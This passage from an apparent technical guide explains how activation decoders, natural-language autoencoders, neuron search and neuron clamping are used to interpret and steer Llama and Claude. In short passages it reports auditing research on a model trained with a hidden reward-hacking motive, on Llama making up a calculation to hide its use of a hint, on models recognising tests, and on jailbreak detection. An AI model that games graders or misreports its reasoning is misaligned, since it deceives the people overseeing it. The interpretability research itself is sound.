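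Showing rival names for a cluster would address a different weakness, which is that users who see one good explanation are less likely to look for another. For the "berry" clusters, Monitor could show "Indian currency" next to "abbreviations with an s", along with the exemplars that favour each. The user could then ask about the letter r in a word without "rs" in the question. If the neurons are no longer active, that supports both names, and a question containing "Mrs" would help to tell them apart. None of the clustering studies discussed here has tested whether rival names make users more accurate. Rival names would also take up more of the screen, and some users would no doubt pick the one they liked better.

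## Asking a trained decoder what a model's activations contain

A Monitor user who finds a cluster about rupees still has to work out how it relates to the answer. Since 2024, researchers have been training language models, called decoders, to do this work by taking in another model's activations and describing them in sentences. A user can ask a decoder "What is the assistant thinking about?" instead of reading a list of labels.

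In LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, the decoder takes activations where it would normally take word vectors. To get training questions with known answers, the researchers give the model under study an instruction, such as to steer a chat toward quantum mechanics, and ask the decoder about activations from that chat. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added more varied training tasks and found that the answers kept improving. They call these decoders activation oracles. In their main example, a model has learned to play Taboo, hinting at the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identifies both the game and the word.

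An oracle gives no evidence for its answer. It takes in the activations as a whole, and a user can't tell which part of them led it to mention, for example, a tree.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Transluce tried to solve this in December 2025 by putting a list of concepts between the activations and the decoder. Huang and colleagues built their Predictive Concept Decoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Monitor covers. At each token, an encoder turns the residual stream at layer 15 into scores for 32,768 concepts and keeps only the 16 highest. The decoder, a copy of Llama with extra trainable weights, receives those concepts and the user's question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit the question. The limit of 16 applies to each token, so a 12-token request can still produce a list of 192 entries.

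The two parts learn together by predicting web text. The researchers cut a passage into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two, the encoder reads Llama's activations on the middle one, and the decoder has to predict the third. Training minimises

−Σ log *p*(next token | concepts, earlier tokens of the third stretch)

Suppose the third stretch begins with "again". The decoder adds 0.92 to the total if it gives that word a probability of 40 per cent, but only 0.22 if concepts about trains and repeated delays raise the probability to 80 per cent. This stage needs no labelled data. However, a concept that merely summarises the passage can lower the total just as well as one that Llama inferred.

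Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer multiple-choice questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their marital status. On questions about gender and age, which they had left out of this training, a decoder that had also trained on at least 36 million tokens of web text did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that reads the full activations.

They also tested the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse. When the jailbreak was a story about a dream, the decoder identified the harmful request half the time, while every rival method, including asking Llama itself, did so less than 30 per cent of the time. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the limit of 16 concepts more than tripled the success rate, so the limited list had apparently left out something important.

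In another test, the user's message gave Llama the answer to a question such as "What is the 9,950th prime?" as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever calculation. Decoders mentioned the hint much more often. The version without the 16-concept limit did best, with LatentQA a close second. The test shows that a decoder can usefully report something Llama's own account leaves out, but because the hint was in the prompt, it doesn't show that a decoder can find something absent from the text.

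More training data improved most of these results. With the limit of 16 concepts, the decoder had little or no success on the hint test until it had trained on 72 million tokens. The quality of the concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook it. So the new encoder isn't clearly a better source of concepts than sparse autoencoders, even though its decoder can answer questions.

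### Natural Language Autoencoders

Natural Language Autoencoders do without a fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. The verbaliser turns the activations at one layer and one token into a few short paragraphs, without being asked a question. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

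1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activations)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activations and learns to favour those that lead to better reconstructions. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to imitate these guesses, then used a penalty to keep its writing close to that style. Translating the explanations into French or shuffling their points made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so there is little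 sign of a code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to discover the motive without access to the training data. The researchers report that it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent without the autoencoder, even when it had other interpretability tools. Autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

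The method also helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) later found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each published case study from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoder may still have saved time, but these cases don't show that anyone needed it.

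### False statements in fluent explanations

The explanations often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text as 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details.

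Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the false claims usually had some connection to the text, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking single claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so the researchers doubt that the reconstruction reward directly encourages the verbaliser to make things up. They worry more that the verbaliser, a full language model, may infer things that the activations don't contain.

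These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. The explanations indicated that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the same difference would appear if the activations encoded only the benchmark's formatting.

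They argue more broadly that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activations, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports evidence for this from a small Qwen model. The experimenters replaced Claude's initial guesses with deliberately false ones. Although 99.3 per cent of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, it explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one. Only 7.6 per cent of the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning. Both usually quoted the last word of the input text correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained to write only the paragraph about the last token explained 67 per cent of the variance.

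In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for true claims during a short final phase of training. This made the claims substantially more accurate with little harm to most other abilities. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, which is another way to avoid false claims.

### Do models explain themselves better than other models do?

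Most decoders start as copies of the model they read. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether starting from a copy helps. They trained several models to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tried them on new features and on whole activations. The scores below are out of 100. The middle column shows how closely a description matches an existing label, and the right-hand column shows how well it predicts where similar activations occur.

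| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B explains its own activations much better than a model almost nine times its size does, but its close relatives explain them nearly as well, so the advantage seems to come from similar activations rather than anything unique to the model. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change if a hint were removed from its prompt. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83 per cent of the time and Llama's 58 per cent. Without this training, Qwen's were right only 9 per cent of the time, so the result gives no reason to trust what a chatbot ordinarily says about itself.

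Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested more varied behaviour from realistic conversations. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how prompt edits would change their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The advantage may depend on the task. There is good reason to use a copy of the model as the decoder when the decoder takes in that model's activations, but a copy may not be needed when the decoder only predicts behaviour from text.

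### Prose answers compared with a neuron list

A neuron list is easier to trace, since each of Monitor's labels leads back to a measured activation and a set of exemplars. A Predictive Concept Decoder's answer is similarly traceable because it can depend only on the listed concepts and the question. With an autoencoder, however, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the activations produced an explanation.

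A trace can still be weak evidence. Huang and colleagues asked their decoder whether Llama, when it refused harmful requests, was "more concerned about the user or itself". The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that includes legal contexts, and they count this as support. But the label begins "tokens like '.'", and a concept that responds to full stops could be active on almost any request. In another example, they list the names "Jeff" and "Luis" as the concepts relevant to the assumption that a user is male, although neither name was in the conversation. Someone who followed that trace would understand the answer a little better but might trust it less.

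Decoders can also add things they merely infer from the prompt, because they have a language model's general knowledge and can reconstruct much of the prompt from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Monitor's labels may be wrong, but it doesn't list a neuron because a concept would make sense in the conversation.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured the problem with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA-trained Llama given activations and an ordinary Llama given only the text both averaged 0.64. With Ministral, another small model, the text alone did better, at 0.68 against 0.61. They also found that when a decoder contains facts that the other model lacks, its answers tend to draw on those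 facts, so they could wrongly suggest that the other model contains them too.

Prose helps non-specialists mainly because it can express relationships. A neuron list might contain "even numbers" and "rewards", while a user can learn from an autoencoder's explanation that even numbers earn a reward. Users can also ask a decoder their own questions and follow up without knowing what a neuron is.

People may mistake a decoder's explanations for a reliable account of what the model is thinking. Anthropic announced its autoencoders as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld describe later press reports that referred to models' actual thoughts. They worry that a regulator might treat the absence of incriminating content in the explanations as proof of innocence. In one safety test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but explanations of 50 randomly chosen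 tokens revealed this suspicion less often than Claude's own words did.

Prose also sounds like an explanation even when it names no cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Neither activation oracles nor autoencoders improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone, and nor did lists of labelled sparse autoencoder features. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly named the cause only 0.6 per cent of the time.

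### Checks a user can run

The easiest check is to give an ordinary chatbot the same prompt and question, without any activations. If it gives the same answer, the decoder may have inferred it from the text. The chatbot should be strong. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a writer's age group, native language or historical period from an autoencoder's explanations than from the writing itself, which suggests that the explanations revealed something Qwen couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so a user with access to Opus would have learned little from the activations.

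A user can also ask the same question about different activations. To test the answer about legal liability, they could use activations from a request for a cake recipe. If liability still appears in the decoder's answer, it probably came from the question. For a closer comparison, the user can change only one detail of the prompt, such as the "rs" in the "berry" question.

Users can also try rewording the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their activation oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. An open question such as "What is the assistant considering?" is less leading than "Is it thinking about money?" An autoencoder takes no question, but the user can generate several explanations at neighbouring tokens, for example on Neuronpedia, and look for recurring themes.

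People who can run the reconstructor have a stronger test. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so this part of the explanation corresponded to something that affected the poem. The test is less conclusive for claims about beliefs. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in another explanation made Opus choose odd numbers more often, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the added activations may simply have acted like a new instruction.

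## Searching neuron descriptions for a concept

A user who already suspects that a concept is involved can search for neurons whose descriptions match it, whereas clustering and decoding start from a conversation. Monitor relies on this search for steering. The user types a phrase such as "Indian currency", and the software must select which of 458,752 neurons to change.

### From a query to a list of neurons

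An embedding model turns each of the roughly 917,000 descriptions into a vector, which the software stores. When a user types a query, the same model embeds it. The software then computes the query's cosine similarity to every stored vector and keeps the *k* descriptions with the highest scores. Monitor uses *k* = 500 to suppress a concept and *k* = 50 to strengthen one. This difference makes sense if neurons the user leaves alone can still represent a suppressed concept, while strongly amplifying a few neurons is enough to make the model mention one.

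Unlike LM-Debugger's keyword search, this method can find descriptions that share no words with the query. The ranking still depends on how someone happened to word the description. Suppose a tiny database has eight descriptions, with these invented similarities to the query "money":

| Rank | Description | Similarity | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amounts in dollars | 0.71 | Yes |
| 2 | Indian currency | 0.64 | Yes |
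| 3 | Interest rates on loans | 0.52 | Yes |
| 4 | River banks | 0.45 | No |
| 5 | Prices in shop listings | 0.43 | Yes |
| 6 | Gold medals in sport | 0.38 | No |
| 7 | "Rs" and "Rp" before numbers | 0.31 | Yes |
| 8 | Names of beans | 0.12 | No |

Precision is the share of hits that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant descriptions that the search finds. With *k* = 3, precision is 100 per cent but recall is 60 per cent. With *k* = 5, both are 80 per cent. With *k* = 7, recall reaches 100 per cent and precision falls to 71 per cent. The description about "Rs", which would best explain the "berry" mistake, ranks below descriptions of river banks and gold medals because its wording is about abbreviations.

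### What goes wrong with a fixed *k*

Monitor's search always returns the 500 neurons whose descriptions are closest to the query, even if the query is a made-up phrase. Suppressing these neurons, about 0.1 per cent of the model's total, may change the answer a little. The same can happen when the query is a real but poorly represented concept, and the user could easily take the change as evidence about that concept.

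Monitor's 500 hits are too few to cover some common concepts. A crude word search of the descriptions finds 3,990 related to the Bible. Even if all 500 hits are relevant, they cover about 12.5 per cent of these, and the 50 hits used for strengthening cover 1.3 per cent. If Llama still quotes Genesis after a user suppresses "the Bible", the other 3,490 neurons may be the reason. But for a narrow concept with only 20 matching descriptions, precision can't exceed 4 per cent, and the user suppresses at least 480 unrelated neurons.

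More units don't necessarily give better control either. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered two small language models with between 100 and 1,500 sparse autoencoder features, ranked by statistics such as how much their activations differed between wanted and unwanted answers. As they used more features, success generally rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. In another test, they built 32 sets, each combining the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets worked better than the top 100, although the results were noisy and a few sets would probably do so by luck.

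Liu and colleagues suspect that autoencoders split one concept into several similar features, only some of which rank highly. When they replaced part of the top *k* with close neighbours of the best features, the success rate improved in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. These gains are modest, but Monitor could do something similar by comparing neurons' output vectors as well as their descriptions.

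Another option is to choose *k* separately for each concept, as Baker (2026) does in *ESSI* for the image generator SDXL. A segmentation model marks where an object appears in generated images, and Baker ranks features by how much more of the total activation they account for in those regions than in regions showing other objects. Baker then uses a simple classifier to distinguish the object from its background based on only the top *k* features, and picks the smallest *k*, up to 64, at which the classifier reaches 95 per cent of its accuracy with all features. If that accuracy is 90 per cent, the target is 85.5 per cent.

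This method needs labelled examples of the concept, which a Monitor user would have to supply as text. The classifier measures only how well the features detect an object, so Baker separately tests whether the same features can remove the object from one image and insert it into another.

### Browsing a map

Marcílio-Jr and Eler object that query-driven tools are limited by how well users know what to search for. Their alternative, Concept Explorer, maps features by the similarity of their descriptions. To keep the map readable, the software takes random walks between neighbouring features and picks the ones it visits most often as landmarks. Users start with the landmarks, select one, and see the features around it.

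In the map's punctuation region, the researchers found a feature that is active on dashes and list markers. A search for "dashes" would presumably have found it too, but few people would think to type that. The map's weakness is that it places features entirely by their descriptions, so a wrong description puts a feature in the wrong region. Users then have even less reason to question the description, because the neighbouring features seem to fit it.

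### Refining a query and checking the hits

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) combines search with several ways to check the results. It covers Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, each with an autoencoder of 16,384 features. After a query, it counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 most similar features come from each layer, ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks. It also plots the similarities of the top 2,000 features and uses GPT-4o to suggest a better query.

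In one demonstration, an expert typed "plant" and accepted the suggestion "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The new query produced higher similarities, but that doesn't prove the search was better, because a phrase like "words related to" may just resemble the style of the descriptions. The expert chose layer 4 and found a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

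ConceptViz then showed a chart comparing how strongly each excerpt activates the feature with how closely it matches the description. One excerpt, in which "plant" meant a factory, activated the feature strongly but matched the description poorly. The expert concluded that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant" but is also associated with botany, and confirmed this by entering new sentences. When the expert amplified the feature, Gemma's continuation of a sentence about a garden included more plants. Suppressing it shifted the text towards surroundings and emotions.

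The checks also distinguished two features that a search for "superhero" might treat as equivalent. One was active on superhero names generally. The other was active on Superman and Harry Potter but not on Hercules or the Monkey King, Sun Wukong, so the expert concluded that it represented characters from entertainment franchises. Li and colleagues selected these examples to demonstrate the system, so they don't show how often a typical search finds a feature that passes such checks.

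### Searching by example

Instead of searching descriptions, a user can search with a text that contains the concept. Neuronpedia runs the text through the model and ranks features by their activations, optionally counting only certain tokens or layers. For a sentence about Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*, selecting just the title brought up a feature that is active on "Great". The search finds whatever is active on the chosen words, which may be more mundane than the concept the user had in mind. Users can also search for neurons, and Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million of them, from nine models, in November 2026.

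Some features are active on almost any text and crowd out the rest, so Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, introduced a filter that hides features active more often than a chosen limit. The filter can also hide the feature being searched for. Lin had to raise the limit to find a feature for words that start with "z", because such a general feature is active more often than one for "zebra". The feature Lin found was active on all 427 Scrabble words beginning with "z", but Lin reports no test on words beginning with other letters, so its precision is unknown.

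SemanticLens, a tool for vision models, accepts either text or an image as the query. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, skip the written description. They take about 30 image patches that strongly activate a neuron, embed them with a version of CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space, and average the results. Each neuron's score for a query is

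similarity to the query − similarity to an empty prompt

Subtracting the similarity to the empty prompt removes resemblance unrelated to the query. Suppose one neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.28 to the empty prompt, and another has 0.26 and 0.15. The first would rank higher in an ordinary search, but its adjusted score is 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the second.

When Dreyer and colleagues searched an image classifier for "person", the search returned neurons for a hijab and for dark skin. They then found that the classifier also used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, which they suggest may point to a fairness problem. Their labelling method leaves a neuron unlabelled if it resembles the empty prompt at least as much as it resembles any label. They could also report that no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Monitor always returns a fixed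 number of results, *k*, so it can't show that nothing matches. Embedding exemplars directly would also avoid the errors that an explainer introduces into a text search, but the results would still be biased by looking only at the strongest activations.

### Does a unit with the right label control the concept?

All these searches find units that are active when a concept is present, but steering requires units that bring the concept into the answer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that these are usually different units.

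They first list the 20 vocabulary tokens closest to a feature's output direction. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. To get its output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They then look up the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions:

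output score ≈ (1 − *r* / *V*) × *p*

Here *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the score is nearly equal to *p* for any token ranked near the top.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the text followed the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Amplifying it produced a fairly natural sentence about a girl with messy hair. Even features with high scores on both measures can be awkward to steer with. Amplifying one whose top token was "contact" made the model output "lenses".

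A label based on the inputs that activate a unit may not predict the unit's effects, which depend on what it writes to the residual stream and how later layers use it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions (2025)* found that labels from top-activating examples are usually better at predicting what activates a feature but generally worse at capturing its effect on the model's output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations (2025)* recommends describing both what activates a unit and what effects it has, with separate explanations if necessary. Paulo and colleagues found that scoring features by the effects of an intervention explains some features that other methods miss.

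Filtering features by output score improved steering. Across thousands of randomly chosen features in two Gemma models, steered texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. The average rose to 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9, while filtering at random made no significant difference. However, the filter and the measure of success use the same tokens, so part of the gain comes from this overlap.

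AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a fairer test. It pairs 1,000 concepts with features and rates the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they include the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. The table shows the combined ratings for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
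| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| All features, as rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| All features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's published results, but relative to their own unfiltered run, scores rose by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose feature failed the test, and a user interested in one of those concepts would have to find another feature. Asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well as using the best features.

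Other results suggest that the number of usable units depends on the model and the test. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, cite earlier work in which only 10 to 15 per cent of CLIP features were meaningfully steerable. By contrast, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, chose 300 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that were more often active on safety-related requests than on neutral text, and all 300 passed an output filter. Amplifying any one of them strongly enough raised the model's refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. Khan and colleagues report no comparison with random features, so steering strongly enough in almost any direction might have had the same effect.

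These studies don't settle the question for Monitor, because they tested features and Monitor changes neurons. Arad and colleagues also tested only amplification, whereas the "berry" user suppressed neurons. Suppressing a neuron that detects "Rs" may well correct the spelling answer, even if amplifying it would never make Llama write about rupees. Monitor could compute output scores for the 50 neurons its search returns for strengthening by running the model once for each. For suppression, attribution to the mistaken answer is probably a better guide.

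### A search procedure

The user should start by searching with several wordings, such as "Indian currency", "rupees" and "abbreviations before prices". Neurons that appear in all three searches are less likely to be there because of a quirk of the embedding. Neurons that appear only for "abbreviations before prices" are also worth inspecting, because they may support a rival explanation.

Next, the user should read the lowest-ranked hits, since the top ten nearly always look relevant. If most of the descriptions around rank 500 are about unrelated subjects, the list is too long. If they are all still about rupees, the search has probably missed many relevant neurons, and the user shouldn't conclude much from a failed attempt to suppress the concept.

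A similarity cut-off can then replace the fixed *k*. To choose one, the user can enter a few nonsense phrases about as long as the query and note the highest similarity they produce. If that is 0.35, a hit at 0.36 for the real query is very weak evidence of a match. In the invented "money" list, a cut-off of 0.40 would keep the top five descriptions, including the irrelevant one about river banks, but drop the relevant one about "Rs", so the user has to read the hits near the cut-off.

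Finally, the user should test the remaining neurons on fresh text, such as ten new sentences about rupees and ten about something else, including near misses like "Mrs" and prices in euros. Each run of the model gives the activation of every neuron, so twenty runs are enough to check the whole list. A neuron that is active on nine of the rupee sentences and one of the others is a good candidate for steering. The user should discard any neuron that is active on all twenty, however well its description matches the query.

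## Clamping neurons to change what the model says

Monitor steers Llama by clamping the neurons a search returns. While the model runs, Monitor overwrites each neuron's activation with a value the user controls. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same, and the user can compare the new answer with the old one.

### Monitor's clamping rule

For every listed neuron and every selected token, Monitor sets

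new activation = λ × *q*, if the current activation has the chosen polarity

and otherwise leaves the activation alone. Here λ is the strength, and *q* is an extreme value for that neuron. For a positive polarity, *q* is the same quantile that Monitor uses to normalise activations. For a negative polarity, it has to be the matching extreme at the other end, a large negative number. Otherwise, strengthening the western side of the neuron that Choi and colleagues found to be negative on Portland and Puget Sound would push it towards the East Coast. The default λ is 0 for suppressing a concept and 0.5 for strengthening one.

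This example uses the invented currency neuron from the "berry" question on four tokens of a longer conversation. The neuron's *q* is 8, and its positive polarity has the label "currency".

| Token | Original activation | Suppressed (λ = 0) | Strengthened (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| price | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| rs | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| berry | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| many | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Strengthening doubles the activation at "rs" and multiplies it by forty at "berry", where the neuron was almost inactive. It lowers the activation at "price", because the activation there, 6, is already more than half of *q*. Few tokens reach that level, so this will rarely matter.

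Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers and the neuron's output vector is (0.3, −0.1, 0.2). At "rs", everything else in the model has so far added up to (1.0, 0.5, −0.3). The neuron normally adds twice its output vector, which gives (1.6, 0.3, 0.1). If it is suppressed, it adds nothing, and the total stays at (1.0, 0.5, −0.3). If it is strengthened to add four times the vector, the total becomes (2.2, 0.1, 0.5). Every later layer then works from the altered numbers, and attention can carry the change to later tokens.

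Suppressing a neuron doesn't always weaken the concept in its label. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies neurons by comparing their input and output weights. In one class, depletion neurons, the gate detects a direction in the residual stream and the neuron's output removes it. If the currency neuron were a depletion neuron, clamping it to zero would leave more of that direction in the stream.

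### Why the sign matters

Without the sign condition, suppressing "currency" would also erase whatever the neuron does when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain why the two polarities can be unrelated. When a neuron's gate *g* is large and positive, Swish(*g*) is close to *g*, so the activation is roughly

*g* × *u* = ((*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²) / 4

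A strongly positive activation therefore requires a large sum of *g* and *u*, and a strongly negative one requires a large difference between them. The input directions that produce them are roughly at right angles, and the researchers treat each neuron as two features.

The sign is still a crude condition, because Monitor's rule applies to every activation with the right sign, however small, including ones that may have nothing to do with currency. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's top activations in Gemma 3 4B were about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features, but activations sampled from the neuron's whole range were more mixed.

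*GAPS* (2026) proposes a finer condition. It selects only units whose activations separate texts with the unwanted concept from texts with the wanted one. At each token, it changes a selected unit only if the unit's current value is more likely under the unwanted concept. For example, if the unwanted concept is rupees and the wanted one is spelling, the method would change a unit with an activation of 2 if that value is common in text about rupees and rare in text about spelling. It would leave the unit unchanged at 0.1 if that value is equally common in both.

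### Why 500 neurons can change an answer when one can't

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post about Gemma-2-2B, estimates that a single neuron changes a token's score by about 0.1 to 0.15 before the model converts scores to probabilities. If Llama gives "0" a probability of 95 per cent and "2" the remaining 5, their scores differ by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. Suppressing a neuron that contributes 0.1 to this gap lowers the probability of "0" to 94.5 per cent, a change no user would notice.

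Suppose a user suppresses 500 neurons. If 60 of them each favour "0" by 0.1, 20 each favour "2" by 0.1, and the rest have no effect, the gap shrinks by 4.0. The probability of "0" drops to 26 per cent and the answer changes. In a real model, the effects don't simply add up, partly because several neurons may have the same function.

Suppressing a large set of neurons can also change an answer by accident. If all 500 neurons had effects of 0.1 in random directions, the total would typically be around 0.1 × √500, or 2.2, and about 9 per cent of such sets would flip the answer to "2". Most neurons chosen at random should have effects weaker than 0.1. Still, a changed answer is poor evidence that the label "currency" is correct unless the user has also suppressed 500 unrelated neurons for comparison.

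Some single neurons are exceptions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports one in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose description concerns the word "is" in references to state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. In most cases they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The same study found that around 200 neurons account almost entirely for how the base version of Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects in simple template sentences.

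The researchers found all of these neurons by attribution on the task. Monitor's search chooses neurons by their descriptions, so it probably needs to select many more to include the few that matter. The Gemma post ranks neurons by how much their activation differs between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient, and changes completions with as few as five neurons.

### Steering one name at a time

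Monitor users can also restrict steering to chosen tokens. Transluce demonstrates this with two characters, Alice and Bob. Raising the activations of fish neurons only at one name's token, and of bird neurons only at the other's, makes Llama associate each character with a different animal.

This works because a clamped neuron writes to the residual stream at the token where it is clamped. When Llama later generates text about Alice, attention can retrieve information from the position of her name, where the user has raised the neurons for one animal but not the other. Raising both sets of neurons at every token might produce a story with fish and birds, but it wouldn't link either animal to a name.

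The sign condition applies here too. If half of the 50 fish neurons are negative at "Alice", the rule raises only the other 25. The number raised might differ for another name.

Transluce reports no success rate, so the demonstration shows that a user can attach a concept to one character, but not how reliably. A user could test the effect by swapping the two sets of neurons. If the animals swap as well, the names and the rest of the prompt are unlikely to have produced them. Writing "Alice is a fish" in the prompt is an easier way to attach the concept, so token-level steering is more useful for finding where in a prompt a concept has its effect, for example whether the currency neurons matter at "rs" or at the end of the question.

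### Is zero really "off"?

Zero is a reasonable value to clamp many neurons to. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the activations of gated neurons peak sharply at zero, with heavy tails on both sides. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found that most neurons in attention heads have activations centred on zero but a minority don't, and it tested replacing an activation with the neuron's most common value.

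Suppose a neuron's activations on four ordinary tokens are 3.2, 2.8, 3.1 and 2.9, and later layers have learned to work with a constant contribution of about 3. Setting the neuron to zero removes that contribution at every token and puts the model in a state that may never have occurred in training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that such an unusual value can itself act as a strong signal. The model's answer may then change because later layers receive unusual input, even if the neuron's label is irrelevant to the answer.

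Researchers often clamp a neuron to its mean over some reference text instead of to zero. The reason given in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) is that the mean deletes information that varies across the reference text and preserves what is constant. For a neuron that stays near 3, this would keep the 3 and remove only the small variations around it. For a neuron that is at 0 on 99 tokens in 100 and at 5 on the other, the mean is 0.05, so the choice between the mean and zero hardly matters.

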